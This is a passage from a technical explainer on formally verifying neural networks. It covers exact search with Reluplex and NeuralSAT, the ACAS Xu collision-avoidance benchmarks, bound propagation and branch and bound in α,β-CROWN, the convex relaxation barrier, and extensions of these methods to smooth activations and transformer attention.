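In an early comparison, Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex and Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, on eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. But the encoding for Gurobi used one very large constant in place of l and u, so the result is weak evidence about mixed-integer programs with tight bounds. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN still uses such programs for smaller networks, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

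### Learning from conflicts

Most modern SMT solvers pair a SAT solver with a program that checks its choices against the arithmetic, a scheme called DPLL(T). Much of a SAT solver's speed comes from conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the solver works out which of them caused the failure and adds a clause that forbids making those choices together again.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to networks with a verifier named NeuralSAT. Its SAT solver has one true-or-false variable per neuron, "active" or "inactive", and the search repeats four steps:

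1. Choose an undecided neuron and set it to active or inactive.
2. Apply the clauses learned so far, which may decide further neurons.
3. Check with a linear program, and then with bounds on the output, whether a counterexample is still possible. The same bounds may show that some undecided neurons can't switch, and these are now decided too.
4. If no counterexample is possible, learn a clause and go back to an earlier choice.

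If every neuron has a value and the linear program still has a solution, that solution is a counterexample. If a conflict remains when there are no choices left to undo, the property holds.

An example from the paper shows how a clause arises. Suppose the solver already has these clauses, written here as rules:

- if neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2;
- if neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active;
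- if neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4;
- neurons 3 and 4 can't both be active.

The solver's third choice made neuron 5 inactive, and its sixth makes neuron 1 active. The rules now force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which breaks the last rule. The solver traces the conflict back to only the third and sixth choices, so it learns the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". Because the fourth and fifth choices played no part in the conflict, the solver returns to the point just after the third, where the new clause makes neuron 1 inactive. A search without learning would keep varying the fourth and fifth choices and could run into the same conflict each time.

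In their largest network, which has 62,464 neurons, Duong and colleagues found that the average learned clause involved 16 neurons and so could rule out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns. They argue that the saving grows with the size of the network. But this network has 2⁶²⁴⁶⁴ patterns in all, so the clause removes only one in 65,536, and a clause of that length would remove the same share in a network of any size.

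The experimental evidence for clause learning is also less direct than the paper suggests. NeuralSAT sometimes restarts, dropping its choices but keeping the learned clauses. On 60 hard problems about image classifiers, it proved 58 properties with restarts and 38 without them. Both versions learn clauses, so the experiment measures the effect of restarts and doesn't show how NeuralSAT would perform without clause learning. The comparison with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, doesn't settle this either. Marabou uses DPLL(T) and bounds but not clause learning, and it could not handle the larger image networks in the study. But it also differs from NeuralSAT in other ways, and its 2021 version scored slightly higher than NeuralSAT on the small networks.

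### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test of exact search is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and considered replacing it with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

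Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3, for example, requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. They checked some properties on nearly all the networks and others on only one, which made 171 checks. Reluplex finished 166 of them:

- Property 4, on 42 networks, took five minutes per network on average.
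- Property 1 took more than two and a half hours per network on average for the 41 networks where it finished, and did not finish on the other four.
- Property 6 took about 50 hours on a single network.
- Property 7, that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, did not finish on the one network tested.

The search also found, after 11 hours, an input that violated property 8. On that input the network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable and the property too strict.

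These times are now out of date. The 2025 verification competition used the same ten properties in 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum settled all 186 within the limit, including those Reluplex had not finished. PyRAT and CORA settled more than 98%, and NNV settled 59%. The property holds in 139 of the checks and has a counterexample in the other 47.

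Faster search over patterns explains only part of this progress. The competition's machines also had graphics processors or dozens of processor cores, and developers had spent eight years tuning their tools on these networks. Because the networks have only five inputs, a verifier can also cut the input region into small boxes in which few neurons can switch. NeuralSAT and Marabou do this for ACAS Xu. But cutting each input's range in half gives 32 boxes for five inputs and 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs, so the approach is impractical for images.

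### When the number of patterns doubles

Local robustness checks that Katz and colleagues ran on one ACAS Xu network show the effect of unstable neurons. Around one of the inputs, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1. A larger neighbourhood leaves more neurons able to switch.

It is even possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. If z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron ReLU(z) is stable and simply returns z. But z also equals ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2, in which both neurons are unstable. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites networks to destabilise their neurons, and the 2025 competition included a set of such problems. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of them, more than any other verifier, although the rewritten problems had three times the usual time limit. (The set also draws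 on larger networks than ACAS Xu, so the rewriting is not the only reason for the lower share.)

Each additional unstable neuron can at most double the number of patterns. With two inputs, every first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, and k lines cut a plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 pieces, so two neurons give at most 4 patterns and 60 give at most 1,831. With 60 or more inputs, 60 first-layer neurons can all switch independently, which gives 2⁶⁰ patterns. A verifier that checked a million patterns per second would need more than 36,000 years to check them all. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and often tens of thousands of neurons, so an exact search can finish only if the verifier rules out huge numbers of patterns at a time.

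## Bounding a network's output and splitting the problem

A verifier can rule out many activation patterns at once by computing a limit that the output can't exceed under any of them. Bound propagation computes such limits layer by layer. The limits are guaranteed, but they may be too loose to prove a true property. The verifier can then tighten them by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part separately. This method, called branch and bound, is the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition.

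### Intervals, zonotopes and star sets

The simplest limits are intervals. To find the largest possible input to a neuron, the verifier uses each incoming number's upper limit where the weight is positive and its lower limit where the weight is negative. The opposite choices give the smallest input. Since ReLU never decreases, applying it to these two values gives limits on the neuron's output.

In the two-neuron network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Each neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound doesn't prove that y ≤ 2.5, although the true maximum is 2. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, but the intervals don't record that the two neurons share x₂.

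Program analysers have used intervals for decades as part of abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. An analyser replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. As Urban and Miné explain, any property that holds for every value in the larger set also holds for the program, but the extra values can cause false alarms.

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs. It describes each quantity as a linear expression in symbols that range from −1 to 1, here x₁ and x₂ themselves. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact. ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier encloses its graph between two parallel lines. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the output can be written as z/2 + ½ + n/2, where n is a new symbol. Adding up the two neurons gives

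y = x₁ + 1 + n₁/2 + n₂/2.

The input x₂ has cancelled out, and y lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is better than before, but the lower limit is worse than the 0 that intervals gave. CORA and PyRAT, two verifiers in the 2025 competition, use zonotopes.

A star set also consists of linear expressions in symbols, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain the symbols. At an unstable neuron, the verifier can cut the star along z = 0 and apply ReLU exactly to each piece. For the two-neuron network, this produces the four triangles of the exact search and the true maximum of 2. The verifier can instead keep one star and add a symbol f for the neuron's output, with the inequalities f ≥ 0, f ≥ z and f ≤ z/2 + 1. This gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, but computing each limit requires solving a linear program. The verifiers nnenum and NNV use star sets. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV starts with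 a coarse approximation and, as long as the property remains unproved, moves on to tighter ones and finally, where possible, to the exact method.

### Linear bounds carried backwards

The three inequalities for f form a triangle around the graph of ReLU, known as the triangle relaxation. In general, if z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the top side is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

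The other two sides are f = 0 and f = z. The mixed-integer encoding produces the same triangle when its variable a may take any value between 0 and 1, so its first linear program also gave y ≤ 3.

Two methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, avoid linear programs by using a single line below the graph, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number between 0 and 1. They then work backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, the verifier goes through these steps:

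1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output with its chord if its coefficient is positive, or with αz if it is negative. (A stable neuron's output is exactly z or 0.)
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat for the earlier layers until only the network's inputs remain, then take the worst corner of the input box.

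A lower limit uses the lines the other way round. For the two-neuron network, the upper limit is

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Because the verifier substitutes numbers only at the end, terms can cancel across many layers. It needs l and u for every hidden neuron, so it first runs the same procedure for each earlier layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. They add that the method still scales to quite large networks because it needs no linear programming solver.

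The slope α matters for lower limits on y. With α = 0 for both neurons, y ≥ 0, which is exact. With α = 1, the limit is y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2. In other networks the steeper line is better. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give this example:

f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The input x₁ lies between −1 and 2, x₂ lies between −2 and 1, and the property is f ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic gives −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 22 and −13 ≤ z₂ ≤ 5. The second neuron's output is subtracted in f, so the lower limit on f uses the upper limit on that output, which is the chord 5(z₂ + 13)/18. Setting α = 0 for the first neuron gives f ≥ −5, and α = 1 gives f ≥ −19/6, or about −3.2.

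CROWN and DeepPoly choose each slope by a rule that keeps the line close to ReLU. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent, making many small changes to improve the limit. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid limit, so the verifier can stop after any step.

For the two-neuron network, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Lower limit on y | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|
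| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| Star set with triangles | 0 | 3 |
| Backward linear bounds, best slopes | 0 | 3 |
| Exact range | 0 | 2 |

### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes can bring the upper limit below 3, because both neurons have positive coefficients in y and α therefore doesn't appear in the calculation. Replacing the chords with other lines doesn't help either. A line that stays above ReLU between −2 and 2 must be at least 0 at z = −2 and at least 2 at z = 2, so it is at least 1.5 at z = 1. At the input (1, 0) both sums equal 1, so any two such lines add up to at least 3, while the true output of each neuron is 1.

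Salman and colleagues show that this limit is general. They consider methods that relax each layer of activation functions separately, with a convex function below and a concave function above. The tightest such pair for ReLU forms a triangle. No method of this kind can give a tighter bound than the exact solution of the problem with every ReLU replaced by its triangle. This limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier, applies to zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly, and α-CROWN can't pass it by choosing better slopes.

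Some verifiers instead use the Lagrangian dual, which replaces the network's equations with penalties and searches for the penalty weights that give the tightest bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual reaches the same barrier for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, even when it starts from the original network with no relaxation.

They then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. Computing the best possible relaxed bound requires solving linear programs for every neuron, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They looked at robust error, the percentage of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some change of at most ε per pixel. An attack gives a lower limit on this percentage, because each success is a counterexample, and a verifier gives an upper limit, because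 each proof removes an image from the count.

These are some of the results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classify handwritten digits:

| Training | ε | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | at least 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | at most 65.7% | at most 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | at least 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
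| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | at least 13.4% | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

The mixed-integer solver ran out of time on some images in the first two rows, so the exact robust error there is unknown. But it is at most 48.7% for the normally trained network, so even the best relaxation overstates it by at least 17 percentage points. The relaxation is much more accurate for the third network, whose training took the relaxation into account.

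Salman and colleagues also compared the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness with the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. For digit classifiers with the first two kinds of training, the attack's ε was 1.5 to 5 times the proven one. This test used only ten images from each of two data sets, and part of the gap may be because the attack missed smaller changes that would also have worked.

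The barrier doesn't apply to relaxations that use more information. The triangle describes a neuron's output only in terms of its input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) proposes a tighter relaxation that also uses the separate numbers that add up to z. For the two-neuron network, it includes these inequalities:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Both follow from x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum, without any splitting. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the verifier adds only those that are needed. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm built on these inequalities did better than the best possible method subject to the barrier. But the relaxation still treats each neuron separately, and according to the paper, finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is as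 hard as the original verification problem.

### Branch and bound

Splitting a problem makes the relaxation tighter because a neuron that can't switch needs no triangle. With chords alone, a verifier can prove y ≤ 2.5 as follows:

- **Neuron 1 inactive.** Its output is 0, so y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This part is proved.
- **Neuron 1 active.** Its output is z₁, so y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits this part again.
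  - **Neuron 2 inactive.** Now y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
  - **Neuron 2 active.** Now y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The proof has three parts, each bounded by 2, and the first covers two of the four activation patterns. In a bigger network, one part can cover many more. If 60 neurons are unstable and the verifier proves a part after 10 splits, that part covers up to 2⁵⁰ patterns. In the worst case, the verifier still has to split on every unstable neuron.

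The order of the splits affects how many parts the search needs. One common score for choosing which neuron to split combines the height of the chord above ReLU at z = 0, which is −lu/(u − l), with the neuron's weight in the bound on the output. If a neuron's score is high, its relaxation probably loosens the bound a lot.

A verifier can also split the inputs, as NeuralSAT and Marabou do for ACAS Xu. For the two-neuron network, the bound x₁ + 2 is already enough to prove the property on the half where x₁ ≤ 0. On the other half, both sums lie between −1 and 2, and the new chords give y ≤ (4x₁ + 4)/3, which is at most 8/3. Splitting this half at x₁ = 0.5 finishes the proof, because y is then at most 2 on one piece and 2.4 on the other. For image classifiers, α,β-CROWN usually splits neurons instead.

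### Putting the splits into the bounds

Assuming that a neuron is inactive adds the constraint z ≤ 0, which excludes part of the input box. The proof for the two-neuron network didn't need this constraint, but other proofs do. Backward linear bounds can't use it directly, because their last step takes the worst corner of the whole box, even if the constraint excludes that corner.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds each split condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Take the network f from *Clip-and-Verify* and suppose its first neuron is inactive, so z₁ ≤ 0 and f = −ReLU(z₂). The chord gives f ≥ −5(z₂ + 13)/18, which is −5 at the worst corner. Since βz₁ is never positive in this part, adding it can only lower the right-hand side, so

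f ≥ −5(z₂ + 13)/18 + βz₁

is also valid. With β = 25/18, x₁ cancels and the limit rises to −25/9, or about −2.8. For a neuron assumed to be active, the verifier subtracts βz instead. Any multipliers that aren't negative give a valid limit, and α,β-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

In this example, even the best β doesn't prove f ≥ 0, because the chord still uses the original range of z₂, from −13 to 5, although z₂ can't be anywhere near 5 when z₁ ≤ 0. According to Zhou and colleagues, β-CROWN could in theory also tighten the ranges of hidden neurons after each split, but there are far too many neurons for this to be practical. Implementations therefore computed these ranges once at the start and kept them.

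### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that rules out impossible combinations of values that the relaxation allows. For instance, the two-neuron network always satisfies

f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1 + x₁,

where f₁ and f₂ are the neurons' outputs. The triangles allow f₁ = f₂ = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), but this inequality doesn't, because 3 is greater than 2. With this one cut, y ≤ 2 follows immediately. Such a cut can link several neurons, so the convex relaxation barrier doesn't apply.

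GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes to bound propagation, again with multipliers. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the cuts came from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver. BICCOS instead derives cuts from the parts that branch and bound has already proved, much as NeuralSAT learns clauses from conflicts. Suppose the verifier has proved y ≤ 2.5 for the case where both neurons are active. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one inactive neuron, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, where a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The mixed-integer encoding also limits each neuron's output to at most 2a, so y ≤ 2(a₁ + a₂) ≤ 2. This proves y ≤ 2.5 for all the remaining patterns in one step.

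Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 30 image-classification problems from the competition's oval22 set. The property to be proved holds in at most 29 of them. β-CROWN proved 20. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS each proved 25, but GCP-CROWN averaged about 64 seconds per proof and BICCOS about 32.

### Discarding parts of the input box

*Clip-and-Verify* uses the conditions from splits to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons at low cost. It has two versions, which α,β-CROWN can combine.

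Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. In the example, z₁ ≤ 0 means x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6. Because x₂ ≤ 1, this gives x₁ ≤ 1, and because x₁ ≥ −1, it gives x₂ ≥ 5/7. The new box has about 6% of the original area. In this box, z₂ ≤ −19/7, so the second neuron is inactive and f ≥ 0. (Zhou and colleagues report only f ≥ −2 for this step, because they keep the first neuron's lower slope at 1.) Shrinking the box tightens the ranges of all neurons at once. For a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, updating the ranges this way took 0.3 seconds per part, compared with 10 seconds for a full new round of bound propagation.

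Complete clipping finds the best range for one neuron at a time. To bound z₂ from above when z₁ ≤ 0, it uses

z₂ ≤ z₂ − βz₁ = (5 − β)x₁ + (7β − 1)x₂ − 7 − 6β

for any β ≥ 0. The largest value over the box is 5 when β = 0. It falls as β grows and reaches −3 at β = 5, after which it rises again. The turning point always lies at 0 or at a value of β where the coefficient of some input becomes zero. The verifier can therefore sort these few values and find the exact optimum without a linear programming solver. If there are several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which is still sound but may miss the optimum.

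Here complete clipping also proves f ≥ 0 for the part where the first neuron is inactive. But the property is false in the other part. At the input (2, 1), z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, so f = −1.

With input splitting, the verifier can also discard inputs for which it has already proved the property. The first bound for the two-neuron network was y ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. Only the inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remain. There both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, each chord becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

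y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

Clipping has thus proved the property without a single split.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three sets of competition problems that α,β-CROWN solves by input splitting. The lsnc set concerns the stability of controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for tasks inside computer systems:

| Problems | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 million | 115 s |
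| | relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s |
| | relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s |
| | complete | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| | relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

The paper's abstract highlights a 96% reduction in subproblems on lsnc, but the running time fell by only 27% because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but made the verifier slower. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three sets.

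Complete clipping is more useful on very hard problems. One test was to prove a stability condition for a network that controls a quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. With relaxed clipping it took 58 hours. With complete clipping it took 22 hours and still had to examine 1.1 billion subproblems. On a larger version of the task, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

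For image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, clipping modestly increased the number of properties proved. On the cifar100 set, β-CROWN proved 119 properties without clipping and 126 with it, while BICCOS proved 121 without and 131 with it. At most 168 of the properties are true, so up to 37 more may be true but too hard for the verifier.

Clipping every neuron isn't worthwhile in these networks. On one smaller image classifier, clipping the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462 and barely changed the average time. Clipping all unstable neurons reduced the number of subproblems to 1,882 but nearly doubled the time.

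### Why graphics processors suit the method

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do fast. All the subproblems in a search use the same weights and differ only in their ranges, splits, slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can bound a large batch of them in parallel.

Linear programming solvers benefit much less from this hardware. Zhou and colleagues replaced complete clipping with Gurobi on one ACAS Xu problem and limited it to ten steps per linear program. The bounds were about equally accurate, but a round of tightening took 2.47 seconds with Gurobi and 0.0028 seconds with clipping. Even a single step took Gurobi 2.08 seconds, mostly for preparation.

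They also tried PDLP, a Google solver whose algorithm suits graphics processors. After 20 steps, it still had no valid bound in 38% of cases. PDLP is meant for single, very large linear programs, whereas branch and bound has to solve millions of small ones. Bound propagation gives a valid bound no matter how many steps it runs, so the verifier can spend a little time on each subproblem and split it again if the bound isn't good enough.

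## Smooth functions, products and attention

A verifier can reduce a ReLU network to linear problems with finitely many splits, but functions such as tanh and sine stay curved no matter how often it splits their inputs. A linear approximation on each part still has some error, which shrinks only as the part gets smaller. The same is true of any network that multiplies two variable quantities. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, multiply such quantities in every layer.

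### Lines around a curve

The graph of tanh is S-shaped, bending upwards below zero and downwards above it. If the whole range of z is positive, the chord between the end points lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. If the range includes zero, the chord may cross the curve. The verifier then draws the upper line from the left end point so that it just touches the curve further right, and the lower line from the right end point in the same way. For z between −2 and 2, this gives

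0.58z − 0.201 ≤ tanh z ≤ 0.58z + 0.201,

with the numbers rounded outwards. The lines are 0.40 apart. If the verifier splits the range at 0, the gap in each half is still 0.28, and if it splits each half again, the gap is at most 0.08. For ReLU on the same range, the triangle is 1 high at z = 0, but a single split removes it completely.

Once the parts are small, halving their width cuts the gap to about a quarter. The error can therefore become arbitrarily small, but it never reaches zero. As with δ-complete solvers, a property that holds with no margin may never be proved.

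The sigmoid needs no separate treatment, because σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). In both cases the verifier can usually choose the tangent, adjusting its point of contact by gradient ascent as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

### Planes around a product

McCormick's inequalities are the standard linear bounds on a product. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Neither x + 1 nor y + 1 can be negative, so (x + 1)(y + 1) ≥ 0, which rearranges to the first of these bounds. The other three follow in the same way:

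- xy ≥ −x − y − 1
- xy ≥ x + y − 1
- xy ≤ x − y + 1
- xy ≤ −x + y + 1

At the origin the product is 0, but both lower bounds give −1 and both upper bounds give 1. No other plane gives a tighter bound there. The product is −1 at (1, −1) and at (−1, 1), and the origin is halfway between them, so a plane that stays below the product at both corners is at most −1 at the origin.

If the ranges of x and y have widths w and h, the error at the centre is wh/4. Halving the range of x alone halves the error. Halving both ranges cuts it to a quarter but creates four parts.

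### Choosing where to split

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended branch and bound to curved functions and products in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their method, GenBaB, splits the range of any quantity that enters a non-linear function and uses multipliers to include the split conditions in the bounds, as β-CROWN does. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

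A ReLU neuron has one sensible splitting point, but a curve has many. For example, tanh between 0 and 4 can be bounded in each part by a chord below the curve and a parallel tangent above it. Splitting at the midpoint, 2, leaves a total area of about 0.59 between the lines. Splitting at 1.3 leaves 0.37, because the curve is nearly flat beyond 2 and splitting there helps little. GenBaB minimises this area in advance for a grid of possible ranges between −5 and 5 and stores the best splitting points in a table. Computing the table took one to two minutes for common activation functions and about 12 minutes for models with products. The same table can be reused for every property of the network.

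GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Calculating the new bound for every candidate would take too long, so it estimates the bound instead. During the first round of bound propagation, it stores linear bounds that express each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. To score a split, it recalculates only the functions that the neuron feeds, then uses the stored bounds for the remaining steps back to the inputs.

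Shi and colleagues tested this on classifiers of small colour photographs in which each colour value could change by 1/255, one step of its 256 levels. They left out problems that plain CROWN could solve and problems where an attack found a counterexample. The table shows how many of 100 remaining problems each version proved within five minutes, for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

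| Activation | No splitting | Splitting with an older score, at the midpoint | With the new score | With the new score and stored points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Choosing which neuron to split mattered more than choosing where to split it, except with GELU, where the two helped about equally. GenBaB's advantage shrinks in wider networks. With 500 neurons per layer, it proved 22 properties of the sine network and 39 of the GELU network, and the older score with midpoints matched it on GELU.

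### Sines in a power grid

One of the verification competition's problem sets, ml4acopf, comes from electricity grids. A neural network receives the demand for power and predicts how the generators should run. The property to verify is that this plan doesn't violate the grid's constraints by more than a tolerance. One constraint is that the power flowing into each junction must equal the power flowing out.

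Calculating the violations takes sines, cosines, squares and products, which the competition's language for properties, VNN-LIB, cannot express. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes VNN-LIB as part of linear real arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers therefore built the calculation into the network as extra layers, so the property only has to limit the final number. The resulting networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters.

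The 2023 version of the set contained 23 problems. An attack found a counterexample to one, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, it proved only 16. GenBaB could prove the 22 properties because the inputs have bounded ranges and the properties evidently hold with enough margin, even though no algorithm can decide every statement that contains sines.

When Shi and colleagues allowed splits only on ReLU neurons, the verifier still proved 21 of the 22, so splitting the sines and products added just one proof.

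### Where attention loses accuracy

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, one for each token. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word or a patch of an image. An attention head computes new information for one token in four steps:

1. It multiplies the vectors by weight matrices, which gives a query for this token and a key and a value for every token it may use.
2. It multiplies the query by each key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. After division by a constant, this is the key's score.
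3. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: the weight of key j is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all keys.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

The first step is linear. In the second, each coordinate contributes a product with its own McCormick error. Each head of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 64 coordinates, so a verifier that bounds each product separately adds up 64 worst cases that may never occur together.

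The third step loses accuracy if the verifier keeps only an interval for each score. Suppose two keys both have score x, with x between −1 and 1, and their values are 1 and 0. The scores are always equal, so both weights are ½ and the output is ½. But the intervals also allow one score to be 1 while the other is −1, so the verifier can only bound the output between 0.12 and 0.88. The fourth step has a similar weakness, because the weights and the values depend on the same input.

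*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact minimum and maximum of a weighted sum when only the score intervals are known. The sum is smallest when the lowest values get their highest possible scores and the remaining values get their lowest. The verifier sorts the values and tries every position for the dividing line between these two groups. With 49 keys, it tries 50 positions instead of 2⁴⁹ combinations of interval endpoints.

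They tested the new bound on small attention networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones. With 49 tokens and ε = 0.03, plain CROWN proved robustness for 46.5% of the correctly classified images, and the new bound raised this to 92.5%. With 16 tokens, the share rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. The method did much worse on a network that distinguishes all ten digits, where it proved robustness for 1.2% at ε = 0.03 and 12.9% at ε = 0.02.

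No method can get tighter limits from the intervals alone. In the example above, the exact limits for the intervals are still 0.12 and 0.88. Tightening them requires knowing that the two scores are equal.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that transformers are hard to verify because of the product of query and key, whereas Rezazadeh and Davoodi blame the softmax. If the query is fixed and each key's token varies within a box or an ellipsoid, an algorithm can find the exact worst case for one head, including the softmax, in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. The fixed-query result is of limited use in a deep model because, after the first layer, a change to one token usually affects the vectors of others.

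The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Earlier verifiers did lose much of their accuracy at the softmax, but sorting a list recovers most of the accuracy that the intervals allow, and no similarly simple method is known for the products. Ataei handles the products and softmax in one optimisation problem. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the resulting bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Each test covered a single head and applied the changes directly to its input vectors, so the results do not prove anything about the whole model.

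### How the error grows with depth

Each layer's output ranges are the next layer's input ranges. If both ranges entering a product are twice as wide as necessary, its error wh/4 is four times as large. Slightly tighter ranges in an early layer can therefore lead to much tighter ranges at the output.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, provide some evidence of this. An older verifier always used the same one of McCormick's two lower planes and the same one of the two upper planes. They let the verifier blend each pair in any proportion and tune the blend for each product. They measured the largest change for which it could prove that a transformer's judgement of a sentence as positive or negative stays the same. Blending made little difference in one-layer models, but in six-layer models the largest provable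 change was up to 3.6 times as large. The comparison is only with the older verifier, and GenBaB already contained the same blend.

### Vision transformers

The competition's ViT set contains two vision transformers, which classify the same kind of small photographs as the networks in the GenBaB experiments. One has two layers and the other has three. Each has about 70,000 parameters and classifies about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The property to verify is that no change of up to 1/255 per colour value alters the answer. Ordinary transformers use layer normalisation, which divides each vector by a measure of its spread and so adds another non-linear step. The designers replaced it with batch normalisation, which rescales by fixed numbers after training.

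Shi and colleagues report results for four similar transformers with one or two layers. After removing the easy problems and those with known counterexamples, they had 300 left. GenBaB proved 242 of them, or 81%. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 22, and DeepT, an earlier verifier designed for transformers, proved 2.

Almost all of this improvement came from splitting ReLU neurons, which these transformers use in the ordinary layers between their attention layers. Splitting only those neurons was enough for 235 proofs, and also splitting products, exponentials and the other functions added seven more.

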